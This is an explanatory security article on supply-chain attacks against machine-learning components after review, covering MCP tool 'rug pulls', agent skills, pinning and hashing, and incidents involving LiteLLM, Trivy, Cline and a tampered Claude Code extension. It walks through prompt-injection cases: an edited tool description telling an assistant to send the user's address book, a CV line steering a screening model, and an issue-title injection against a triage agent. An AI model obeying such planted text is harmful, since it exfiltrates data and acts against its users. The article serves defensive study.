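# How machine-learning components are compromised after they have been reviewed

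## Reviewing a component once and running it many times

Developers build most of a machine-learning system from other people's work. They download software packages, training data and model files, connect the system to outside services, and increasingly give it written instructions published by strangers. Someone usually checks each part before it is adopted, but often nobody checks it again. A supplier, or an attacker who has taken over the supplier's account, can therefore pass the check with a harmless part and change it later.

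For example, an office worker connects an AI assistant to a weather tool on Monday. The assistant shows her the tool's description, one line about fetching a city's forecast, and she approves it. On Friday the tool's operator adds a sentence to the description telling the assistant to send the user's address book with each request. The tool's name and icon stay the same. Her approval still applies because the software stored it under the tool's name, so the next time the assistant loads the tool, it reads the new sentence, which she never approved.

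The weather tool is a component, meaning any part of a machine-learning system that its builders got from someone else, whether code, data, model weights (the numbers a model learned in training), instructions or a remote service. Her approval was an install-time review, a one-time check by a person or a scanner when a component is adopted or approved. The Friday edit was a run-time mutation, a change after that review to what the component contains, fetches or does when the system uses it. Security researchers call it a rug pull when whoever controls a component lets it behave well until people have adopted it, then changes it.

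### Why a sentence can act like a program

The Friday edit changed no code on the worker's machine, but it still matters because of how an AI agent works. An agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and then does it by calling tools, such as a search function, a mail account or a command line. According to *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), the agent splits the user's request into smaller goals, plans a sequence of actions, and turns each action into a tool call, reading the result before going on.

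The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common way to find and use such tools. In Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, a developer exposes data or functions through an MCP server, and the AI application that connects to it is the client. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns a tool definition for each one. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, specifies a name, a description and a schema of expected parameters for each definition, along with some optional fields. The client passes these definitions to the model as context, and the model reads them to choose its tools.

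Under the same specification, the list may change over time. A server that has declared support for change notices "should" send one to subscribed clients, but does not have to. The July 2026 version also lets a client cache the list for a period suggested by the server, which is five minutes in the specification's sample response. A client that followed that hint could read fresh definitions many times a day after a single approval. The protocol is widely used. The project's release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month.

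An agent skill is a bundle of written instructions that an agent loads and follows. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a folder containing one file, SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and the instructions. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and images. Agents load skills in stages. At startup the agent reads the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). It reads the rest of SKILL.md when it decides that the skill fits the task, and opens the other files only when it needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* points out that a skill can therefore carry a practically unlimited amount of material. A reviewer who stops at SKILL.md has read only part of what the agent may later follow. Anthropic advises users to audit a skill from a less trusted source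 thoroughly before using it and to look for instructions that send the model to outside network addresses, which is sound advice for an install-time review.

Ordinary software can keep instructions separate from data. In a parameterised database query, for instance, the developer fixes the command beforehand, and the database treats the user's text only as a value. Language models have no such separation. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only ever predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In his example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. The model may obey that sentence even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data. Engineers call this prompt injection.

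Operating systems defend against the equivalent attack on memory with Data Execution Prevention, which marks a region of memory as either writable or executable, so that an attacker cannot run what they write there. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) treats defences against prompt injection as attempts to do the same for language models, but acknowledges that none yet provides a robust boundary. Researchers disagree about whether such a boundary is possible. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same vector space with no enforced separation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the question as an open research problem. Even if the proof holds, it rules out only perfect prevention in such models,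 so defences that work most of the time may still be possible.

The dispute matters less for tool definitions and skills, though. A skill is an instruction that its users want the model to follow, unlike a CV, which is data that a model might mistake for an instruction. If the system treated tool definitions as instructions, even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would let the Friday sentence through. Editing a description is therefore in effect editing the program, and a reviewer who reads the scripts but skims the prose has not fully reviewed that program.

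### The older bug: time-of-check to time-of-use

A component changing between review and use is a larger, slower version of a problem programmers have studied since at least the 1990s, called time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU). MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists it as *CWE-367*, which covers any product that checks a resource before using it, when the resource can change in between and invalidate the check.

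In the standard example, a program runs with administrator's privileges on behalf of ordinary users. When a user tells it to write to report.txt, the program first checks with the operating system that this user may write to that file. After the check passes, but before the program opens the file, the user replaces report.txt with a link to the system's password file. The program then writes to the password file, using privileges that the user never had. MITRE traces the fault to the use of a file's name in both steps, since a file handle would have kept referring to the same file. The name is a mutable reference, meaning a name, tag, branch or web address whose content can change while the reference stays the same. MITRE also lists a case closer to supply chains, in which an attacker could install an untrusted browser add-on by replacing its file after the browser had verified it and before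 the browser ran it.

Machine-learning components have the same problem, because an approval can stay in force after the approved component has changed. An attacker on a file system may have only microseconds to make the swap, but agents leave a longer gap because the model takes time to read one result before it makes the next call. Lilienthal and Hong measured an average of 1.7 seconds between a vulnerable pair of tool calls in a simulated Slack workspace, and cut it to 0.07 seconds by combining the two calls into one operation. They labelled 66 test tasks by hand and found that 56 left room for such a race. The literature on these races is still thin. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers on them, *Mind the Gap* and a follow-up that found the same race in ten open-source browser agents.

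With an adopted component, the gap between check and use opens at the review and lasts as long as anyone uses the component, which can mean weeks or longer. The attacker does not have to act quickly and can wait until the component has enough users to be worth the trouble. The attacker may well be the supplier, who is entitled to publish updates, so the change need not look like a break-in. MITRE suggests shortening the time between check and use, while granting that this does not fix the problem, but a developer who adopts a component to run it for a year cannot shorten it much. MITRE's advice to lock the resource *before* checking it applies better here, because it ensures that the program uses what it checked.

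### The pattern and its four routes

A system uses a component some time after it has been reviewed and approved. The approval applies to what the system uses only if the content is identical to what was reviewed and the review covered everything that content can do.

A component's behaviour, B(c, e, x), depends on its own content c, any outside material e it uses while running, and the circumstances x (the date, the user, the input). A reviewer sees B(c, e0, x) only for the material e0 that existed at the time and the few circumstances they tried. When the system runs the component later, the behaviour is B(c′, e1, x1), for the content, material and circumstances at that time. A difference can enter in four places.

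1. New content under an old name: the weather tool's operator rewrites its description, and the approval stays attached to the name.
2. Reviewed content that points to unreviewed content: a skill tells the agent to fetch the current house style from a web page, and the page's owner edits the page.
3. Unchanged content with a hidden condition: a script behaves well until 1 March and copies files to a stranger afterwards, and the reviewer ran it in February.
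4. Alteration in place after loading: the model file on disk is the approved one, but someone changes the copy in the machine's memory.

Real attacks do not always divide this way. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, groups several of them under "rug pull". One is a server that passes a security review and then swaps its tool descriptions, putting new content under an old name. Others are a server whose code acquires a backdoor and a server whose dependencies turn malicious. In those two cases, the approved text stays the same while the unreviewed code behind it changes. A user who compared the approved definition with the current one would catch only the swapped description. *MCP-38* also lists gradual drift, a series of small changes that are not alarming individually. Asking the user to re-approve each change may not help much unless someone also compares the latest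 version with the first.

The requirement that a review cover everything c can do is hard to meet, even when no one has hidden a trigger. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested five publicly available skill scanners, in their default configurations, on 28 clean skills and 36 compromised variants. The malicious instructions were in teaching images inside the skill folders, not in the text. The best scanner flagged four of the 36 compromised packages (11.1%), and two scanners flagged fewer than 6%. Even these figures overstate how well the scanners detected the attacks, since most of the alerts concerned content that the clean versions also contained. Nothing had changed after the review in this experiment; the scanners missed the instructions because they mainly read text and code. A scanner that also interpreted images might do better.

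Alteration after loading is the most unusual of the four, but researchers have shown it is possible. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the attack on NVIDIA graphics processors with GDDR6 memory, which many people use to run models, and the flipped bits cut models' accuracy by up to 80%. Such an attack sabotages a model, but making the model obey an attacker would probably be harder.

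### What a hash, a pin and a signature can settle

A content hash is a short value that a fixed procedure computes from a file's bytes. Changing any byte changes the value. SHA-256, a common procedure, produces a 64-character value whether the file holds one sentence or a hundred gigabytes of weights, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same value.

Pinning, the closest equivalent to MITRE's lock, means fixing a dependency to one exact version, commit (a recorded snapshot of source code) or content hash. Pinning to a hash is strictest. Pinning to a version number relies on the registry's operator never allowing different content to be published under the same number.

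Suppose a reviewer approves a folder called invoice-reader, which contains a page of instructions and a script, and records the hash of the whole folder. Before every run, the agent's software recomputes the hash and stops if it has changed.

| What happens after the review | Hash before the next run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher puts new instructions under the same name | 02b9 | Detected; the run stops |
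| The instructions point to a web page, and its owner edits the page | 7c1e | Missed |
| The script reaches the date on which it turns harmful | 7c1e | Missed |
| An attacker alters the loaded copy in memory | 7c1e | Missed |

A hash check fully solves the problem of new content under an old name if the software repeats it before each use. Software that checks only at download would miss a file that someone later swaps on disk. A hash check protects against the edited web page only if the reviewer hashes the page too, but then the agent no longer gets the current version, which was presumably the reason for linking to it. It can't detect the date trigger, because the file that runs on 1 March is identical to the one the reviewer approved. To catch the change in memory, the software would have to hash the loaded copy repeatedly while the model runs.

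Detecting a change also creates work. The hash changes when a publisher fixes a security hole, just as it does when one is introduced. Somebody then has to review the new version or keep running the old one with its known flaw.

A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key or identity vouched for these exact bytes. If an outsider tampers with invoice-reader on its way to the user, the signature no longer matches and the check fails. But the check passes if the publisher writes the bad instructions and signs them, or if a thief signs them with the publisher's key. With the weather tool, the user's side could hash the tool definition on Monday and catch the Friday edit, but it couldn't hash the code behind the tool, because that code runs on the operator's machine.

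## Where a machine-learning system can be compromised through its suppliers

Suppose an insurer builds an assistant that reads claim letters and drafts replies. The insurer's engineers write a few thousand lines of code, and nearly everything else comes from suppliers. These suppliers differ in what they can change afterwards and in how much of a change the insurer could notice.

### What the insurer gets from others

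The insurer trains its model on graphics processors rented from a cloud company, which chooses the machines' firmware and drivers. Customers seldom inspect either and mostly rely on the contract and the chip maker's reputation. The chips don't change, but the cloud company can update the firmware and drivers at any time.

Engineers building a machine-learning system install software packages: a training framework such as PyTorch, a library for calling models, and the other packages these depend on. A company or a few volunteers maintain each package and publish new versions through a public registry. Engineers usually check a package's popularity and scan it for known flaws, but read little of its code. An installation script set to fetch the latest version may install different code from one day to the next. Many teams also start from a container image, a ready-made copy of a whole software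 environment. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020, revised July 2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes attackers who overwrite an existing image's name or tag so that automated build systems pull the attackers' image instead.

The training data combines the insurer's old letters with a public dataset. Whoever hosts the dataset can replace its files. A large dataset is often only a list of web addresses, so the owner of each site controls a small part of the data. Engineers typically read a sample of the data. The insurer may also pay an outside firm to label examples, and MITRE warns that an attacker could poison the data by altering those labels. Changes made to the dataset after a model is trained don't affect that model, but they will affect the next one if the engineers download the data again.

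Few insurers train a model from scratch, so this insurer starts from a base model on a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people download models by name. The publisher can replace the files without changing the name. Engineers run benchmarks on the model and scan its files for malicious code, because files in some formats run code stored inside them when loaded. They can't read billions of weights the way they would read a script.

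The engineers add an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts the model to German letters. They also download a converted copy of the model, whose weights a volunteer has rounded so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Adapters and converted copies often come from people unconnected with the base model's publisher, so the insurer learns little about them from a good review of the original. A converted copy often includes a chat template, which formats a conversation into the text the model receives. MITRE lists such templates among the bundled parts that can change a model's behaviour without exploiting a software flaw.

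Before every conversation, the assistant reads a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. The insurer wrote part of it and took the rest from a vendor's prompt library. A manager read the whole text once, but if the application fetches the vendor's part by name each time it starts, the vendor can change that part after the manager has read it.

The insurer's assistant looks up repair prices through an MCP server and follows a skill on how to word a refusal. The server's operator controls the tool definition and the code behind it. Staff reviewed the definition on an approval screen, which may show less than the model receives. The skill is a folder on the insurer's disk, so it stays the same until a person or an automatic updater replaces it. Any web page it links to can change sooner.

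The assistant sends difficult claims to a larger model that another company hosts. The host controls the weights, the filters and any instructions it places before the insurer's own. The insurer can test the service only by sending it questions, and the host can change it without telling anyone. The insurer could keep and hash its own copies of the packages, data, weights, prompts and skill, but it can't do this for the rented hardware or for the code and models that run on other people's machines.

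### How the published taxonomies sort these attacks

MITRE's ATLAS divides supply-chain compromise into six types, according to the part affected: hardware, AI software, data, models, container registries and agent tools. MITRE grades each type by the evidence for it. Hardware attacks are "feasible", container-registry attacks are "demonstrated", and the other four are "realized", which means that attackers have used them in real incidents. ATLAS does not separate these types by whether the part was compromised before or after a review.

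On 30 March 2026 MITRE added a separate entry, "AI Supply Chain Rug Pull", for components that are compromised after they have been reviewed. MITRE reasons that developers examine a dependency most closely when they first consider it. It grades the technique as realized. A related entry covers attackers who first build up downloads, stars and a history of honest projects, so that the component passes both human and automated trust checks.

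ATLAS also separates the time of an attack from its location. Its entry on tool poisoning covers malicious text in a tool's definition, malicious code in its implementation and malicious content in its responses. Any of these may be present when the tool is first published or be added later in a "rug pull". An analyst can therefore record both that an operator altered a tool's code and that the operator did so after the tool was adopted.

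The rug-pull entry describes an attacker who published the component in the first place, so it poorly fits a thief who takes over an honest publisher's account, even though the effect on users is the same. MITRE's advice also covers less than its taxonomy. MITRE recommends verifying the checksums of all AI artifacts, but it assigns that measure to planning, data preparation and model engineering, not to deployment and maintenance, when a changed component would do its damage.

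The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software-security non-profit, publishes one list of ten broad risks for language-model applications (2025) and another for agents (2026). *MCP-38* rates both as covering MCP only partially, and notes that a rug pull falls under several categories in the agent list without matching any one of them. *MCP-38* was arguing for a new taxonomy, so it had some reason to find gaps in the old ones. idvorkin-ai-tools' *Supply Chain*, an unofficial summary of the supply-chain entry in the language-model list, concentrates on parts that are already compromised when they arrive, including backdoored base models, poisoned datasets and tampered adapters that someone merges into a trusted model.

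The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks in its taxonomy, AI 100-2, by the type of machine learning, the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These stages don't separate attacks that happen before a review from those that happen after it. Poisoning a dataset counts as an attack on training whether it happens before the insurer samples the data or a week afterwards, but a thorough review could catch only the earlier attack. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on AI supply chains (2025) maps individual risks to NIST's categories where one applies, and maps the guidance as a whole to ATLAS's supply-chain entry.

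Researchers have also produced taxonomies for MCP alone. *MCP-38* merges several that sometimes use different names for the same attack, including a benchmark with 12 types of attack and a collection of 31 attacks. Its rug-pull entry merges too much. It covers swapped descriptions, backdoored updates, compromised dependencies, gradual drift, and a server that redirects the client to another network address. The new address can return the approved description word for word, so the client has to authenticate the server itself. A hash of the installed package catches a backdoored update if the package runs on the user's machine. That hash may still match after a dependency becomes malicious, because the dependency is a separate package that needs its own pin.

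*MCP-38* splits threats that have different mechanisms or need different mitigations, and that rule should have prevented this grouping. The catalogue also has separate entries for supply-chain compromise and missing integrity checks, so two analysts could file the same backdoored update under different numbers. The grouping could also mislead buyers, because a vendor whose product compares tool descriptions can truthfully claim to detect rug pulls and still miss at least three of the five.

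### Components that were malicious from the first day

Checking a component again later does not help if it was already malicious when the user chose it. In 2025 a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing an extension called "Solidity Language" in Cursor, an AI code editor based on Microsoft's VS Code. According to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*, the security company Kaspersky found that the extension copied the logo and description of a real one for Solidity, a programming language, but provided none of its functions and instead installed software that steals passwords and wallet data.

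The fake extension ranked fourth in search results on Open VSX, the registry Cursor used, while the real one ranked eighth despite having more downloads (61,000 against 54,000). Kaspersky thought this was probably because the fake had been updated more recently. After it was removed, another fake appeared with the same name as the real extension. Its publisher had replaced the lowercase l in the developer's surname with a capital I, which looks identical in Cursor's font. Pinning would have kept either fake in place, so the user needed a better check at installation, particularly of who the publisher was.

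Attackers use the names of AI products in the same way. SmarterMSP described a professionally branded editor extension called "ClawdBot Agent", which installed a remote-control program when the editor started.

Coding assistants based on language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker who guesses or observes such a name can publish malware under it, and the next user who follows the same recommendation installs the malware. MITRE lists these invented names among the ways to compromise AI software. A content hash does not help here either, because the user never had a good version to compare with.

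According to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*, the security firm Koi found that Cursor, Windsurf and two other editors were recommending extensions that existed in Microsoft's marketplace but not in Open VSX. Anyone could have claimed the missing names there. In *Flawed extension scanning*, a post on Cursor's forum, one user reported that Cursor had carried over the list of extensions from their old VS Code installation and installed a malicious extension that someone had published in Open VSX under the name of one of them.

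This is a single user's account. If it is accurate, the user had accepted an extension's name in one registry and then received a stranger's code under the same name from another. The malicious extension itself never changed, but for the user, the content behind the name did.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

Cursor's marketplace delivered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension, which connects Anthropic's coding agent to an editor, under the real extension's name. News reports in November 2026 described the extension as "fake", though it was not an impersonation. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor's explanation that the attacker placed unauthorised copies of the extension directly on the cache that served the marketplace.

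The attacker reached that cache through another supplier. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension Incident* gives the sequence:

1. Cursor issued an access key to Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, and Fireworks exposed it.
2. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding-agent sessions, some of which contained further credentials.
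3. Those credentials opened some of Cursor's internal tools.
4. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen internal credential to put the altered extension in the marketplace cache.

The marketplace served the altered versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, as legitimate updates for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received them.

Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) includes an analysis by the security firm Phorion, which found that the attacker had added a block of code to the start of what otherwise looked like the standard extension. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, without a click from the user. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in to the machine, then opened a connection through which the attacker could return. It also reported the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked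 like passwords or access keys. The remote login failed on most machines because the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to turn it on.

Phorion initially reported finding the package on Open VSX, which conflicts with Cursor's later account. Cursor knew more about its own servers and had investigated for weeks before giving that account. The tampering seems to have happened downstream of Anthropic. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Microsoft its own systems had not been breached, and that Microsoft found no malicious version on its own marketplace or on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

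Developers who already used the extension and updated it that morning received a malicious version under the same name. They would have avoided the attack by staying on the earlier version. Developers who first installed it that morning had no earlier version to compare it with, because the component was malicious from the day they started using it. In both cases, comparing the file with the one on Microsoft's marketplace might have exposed the change, if Anthropic had published the same version there. Uninstalling the extension was not necessarily enough, since the malicious code had placed startup scripts elsewhere on the machine.

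The case also shows the gap in ATLAS's rug-pull entry. Anthropic published a legitimate extension and never acted against its users, so the attack fits better under the general entry for compromised AI software.

### Which routes attackers have used

The table below compares the supplied parts across the four routes by which a component can come to differ from what its reviewer saw. "Incident" means a documented event in real use, and "demonstration" means that researchers have shown the attack but no real case is well known. A dash means that neither is well known, though either may exist.

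| Component | New content under an old name | Reviewed content points to unreviewed content | Unchanged content with a hidden condition | Alteration after loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and drivers | Incident outside machine learning | – | Demonstration | – |
| Software packages | Incident (LiteLLM, a library for calling models) | Incident (PyTorch's nightly builds) | Incident outside machine learning | Incident outside machine learning |
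| Training data | Demonstration | Demonstration | Demonstration | – |
| Base models, adapters and converted copies | Demonstration | Demonstration | Demonstration | Demonstration (GPUHammer) |
| Tools and skills | Incident (postmark-mcp, an email tool) | Demonstration | Demonstration | – |
| Hosted models and system prompts | Incident (xAI's chatbot Grok) | Demonstration | Demonstration | – |

In December 2022, attackers compromised a package that PyTorch's nightly test builds depended on. A developer could have checked PyTorch's own code carefully and still installed the malicious dependency.

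The entry for tools covers both malicious changes to a tool's code, which MITRE grades as realized, and malicious text in a tool's definition, which it grades only as demonstrated. The evidence for the weather-tool attack, in which the operator edits one sentence of the tool's definition, is therefore weaker than the evidence for an ordinary backdoor in the tool's code.

All the incidents within machine learning fall in the first two columns. Attackers who can push an update, or take over something that a component fetches, have little need for a subtler method. The record is probably also skewed toward attacks that are easier to detect. Anyone who kept the old version of a component can compare it with the new one, but a model with a hidden trigger may behave exactly like a clean model until somebody supplies the trigger. Attackers may already have used hidden triggers without anyone noticing.

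## Malicious releases of trusted packages: LiteLLM, Cline and postmark-mcp

Between September 2025 and March 2026, users of three packages for AI developers received harmful or unauthorised releases under names they already trusted: LiteLLM 1.82.7 (followed minutes later by 1.82.8), Cline 2.3.0 and postmark-mcp 1.0.16. Users' package installers fetched these releases in the normal way.

### How a new release reaches its users

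A package registry is a public site that stores packages and serves them by name and version number. Python developers mostly use the Python Package Index (PyPI), and JavaScript developers use npm. Anyone can open an account and publish. To release a new version of an existing package, a publisher needs a credential that the registry has linked to that package. This is often an API token, a long string that a program uses in place of a password. The registry checks the credential, but usually nobody there reads the code before users can install it. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the site receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and works with outside researchers who scan packages and report malware.

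A software project lists the packages it needs, usually with a range of acceptable versions. In npm's notation, ^1.12.1 accepts version 1.12.1 and any later version below 2.0.0. By convention, publishers raise the first number when an update may break other people's programs, so developers use such a range to get bug fixes and small additions automatically. npm has no way to enforce this convention, so an attacker can give a malicious release the version number of a minor bug fix.

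A package's dependencies can have dependencies of their own, which are installed too. An engineer who installs an agent framework may therefore get LiteLLM, a library for calling many companies' language models, without having asked for it.

A lockfile stops versions from drifting. The installer works out one exact set of versions, records it with a content hash for each file, and afterwards installs only those files. PyPI warns that the output of `pip freeze`, a common Python command, is not a lockfile, because it records names and version numbers without hashes. Lockfiles also go out of date, so many teams use a bot that proposes newer versions for a developer to accept. A developer who accepts many proposals in a short time has probably not reviewed every package.

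Suppose the insurer's engineers carefully reviewed LiteLLM in January and specified that their assistant needs version 1.80 or later. Their build server reinstalls everything daily at 10:45 UTC. On 23 March 2026 it installs 1.82.6, and on 24 March it installs 1.82.7, which contains malware. The server installs 1.82.7 without anyone at the insurer deciding to trust it, because the engineers had approved a package name and a version range in January, and the attacker's release matched both.

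### Trivy's movable tags

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner that looks for known flaws in software. Many projects run Trivy on every build through GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. The service lets projects use ready-made steps, called actions, that other people publish. Aqua Security, the company that maintains Trivy, publishes trivy-action, which runs the scanner, and setup-trivy, which installs it.

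Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first break-in to late February 2026, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build automation and stole a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, adds that the team replaced the credentials over a few days. An attacker with a still-valid token could have copied the new secrets as the team created them.

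At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags and all seven of setup-trivy's. A tag is a label, such as 0.28.0, that points to a commit, and anyone with enough rights over the project can point it at a different commit. A developer who had asked for trivy-action 0.28.0 appeared to have pinned that version, but the next build ran the attackers' code even though the developer's own files had not changed.

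For each tag, the attackers took Trivy's current code, replaced one script, and disguised the change by copying the author, dates and message from the commit the tag had previously pointed to. The new script stole credentials from the build machine before running the real scan, so developers saw their usual results. A close look would have exposed the forgery, because GitHub had signed the original commits but not the new ones, and each new commit was dated earlier than the commit it was built on, often by years.

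GitHub also offers immutable releases, which are supposed to stay fixed once published, and it displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the moved tags. Aqua suspects that the attackers moved the tags first and then published immutable releases, which would have locked in the malicious version. Aqua gives two different reasons why tag 0.35.0 escaped. One is that immutable releases protected it, and the other is that it already pointed to the commit the attackers used as their base. Only the first would be a reason to rely on the feature, but Aqua advises against relying on it and tells users to pin actions to the full commit hash.

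The attackers also released a malicious version of the scanner itself and, three days later, two malicious container images. The table lists the periods from the advisory in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33634*.

| Trivy component | Malicious version available (UTC, March 2026) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| trivy-action | 19th, about 17:43, to 20th, about 05:40 | About 12 hours |
| setup-trivy | 19th, about 17:43 to 21:44 | About 4 hours |
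| Scanner program 0.69.4 | 19th, 18:22 to about 21:42 | About 3 hours |
| Container images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22nd, 15:43, to 23rd, about 01:40 | About 10 hours |

### From the scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to scan their own code. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company, describe how this exposed its publishing credentials. Every build step shared one environment on CircleCI, a commercial build service, and the long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and elsewhere were stored there as ordinary settings. The developers had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so the build ran a compromised copy, which could read the credentials even though a scanner doesn't need them.

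The moved tags may have played no part in this step, because they belong to GitHub Actions, while Dholakia and Jaff say the build ran on CircleCI and blame an unpinned Trivy package. LiteLLM may have downloaded the newest scanner program or container image while a malicious one was available. If so, pinning an exact earlier version would have protected it. Pinning an exact earlier version of trivy-action did not protect users unless they pinned it by commit hash.

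On 24 March the attackers used the stolen token to upload two releases to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's build system. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the release of version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC, and the security company Integrity360 puts 1.82.8 at 10:52. The malware was never in the source code on GitHub, so a developer who reviewed that code would not have found it.

In version 1.82.7, the attackers put the malware in one file of LiteLLM's gateway, and Python ran it only when a program loaded that file. In version 1.82.8, they added a second file of a type that Python processes whenever it starts. Proulx (2026), of Boost Security, points out that once this version was installed, the malware could therefore run without the victim using LiteLLM. The malware gathered login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and the contents of environment variables (settings that programs read from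 the operating system). It then encrypted this data and sent it to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own.

According to Integrity360, the added file exposed the attack by accidentally making Python processes multiply until they crashed a machine at FutureSearch, whose researchers then found the malware. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the company was the first to report it to PyPI, and that someone using the owner's account closed the public discussion on GitHub while hundreds of bots flooded it with spam. Proulx attributes the closure to the attackers, who had taken over a GitHub account. They also made 70 of the company's private repositories public and wiped 182 personal ones.

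### How long, how many and who was harmed

LiteLLM reported that the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI counted 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before the first user report. PyPI's figure is more credible, since its own staff imposed the quarantine. It is also safer to use when investigating a machine, because the shorter figure would exclude a computer that installed LiteLLM at noon. LiteLLM's own instructions go beyond its estimate and cover installations up to 16:00, by which time the files had been deleted.

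The malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads. That is just under 800 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute. PyPI infers that 40 to 50% of all installations were unpinned and fetching the latest version. The estimate is rough, because the usual rate is an average that includes nights and weekends, while the attack happened on a Tuesday during European working hours. The number of victims may be lower than the number of downloads, because a build server that reinstalls its packages for every test can account for dozens of downloads.

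Users were safe if they had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version or used its official container image, whose developers had pinned its dependencies. Others got the malware without choosing LiteLLM, because they installed an agent framework or MCP server that depended on it without pinning a version.

The best-known victim is Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor had confirmed a breach linked to the LiteLLM attack, but that claims about exposed customer datasets remained unconfirmed. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, called Mercor's confirmation the first by a victim. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, though it had no way to count the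 others. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor, and that a class action affecting more than 40,000 people had followed.

Three days after compromising LiteLLM, the attackers put malware into Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals publishing tokens from developers' machines, and attackers use those tokens to put malware into more packages. The code used in the Trivy attack was labelled as the work of TeamPCP, a known criminal group. Aqua says the label could be a false flag but finds the attribution plausible because the methods resemble the group's earlier work.

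Afterwards, LiteLLM compared each of its published releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the matching commit in its source code and found no tampering. The same comparison would have exposed 1.82.7 on the day of its release, since the malware was only in the published package.

### Cline 2.3.0

Cline is an open-source coding agent available as an editor extension and as a command-line program on npm. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, traces the token's exposure to another AI agent.

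In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the build machine, so an attacker could attempt a prompt injection through a report's title. The agent's workflow had no publishing tokens, but it shared a cache, a store of files kept between runs, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could fill the cache to force out the genuine files, then plant altered ones under the same names. The next nightly release workflow would load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

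The security researcher Adnan Khan reports in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could exploit this flaw from 21 December to 9 February. Khan had reported it on 1 January, but Cline did not act until he published it. The developers then removed the vulnerable workflows within half an hour and began replacing their tokens. Rizwan admits that they deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked npm's management page, which listed no active tokens, but that page did not show the exposed token, which still worked eight days later.

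The intruder changed only the version number and added an install script, a command that npm runs automatically when it installs a package. The script installed OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that can control much of a user's computer. Rizwan calls the payload benign. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, describes it as a dangerous foothold, because OpenClaw has broad access to files and commands and keeps a service running in the background. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, says the script never installed or started that service, and compares the attack to a prank. This addresses most of Likhith's concern, since a program that isn't running is of little use to an attacker.

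The install script in Cline 2.3.0 fetched the newest version of OpenClaw, so a reviewer could have read every line of the package without learning what it would install later. The intruder could just as easily have used an install script to steal credentials.

Cline published a clean version after about eight hours. Likhith reports roughly 4,000 downloads of 2.3.0 in that time. Plate reports 418,545 downloads in the preceding month, an average of about 4,600 every eight hours. Most people who installed Cline in the eight hours before the clean version came out therefore probably got the unauthorised release.

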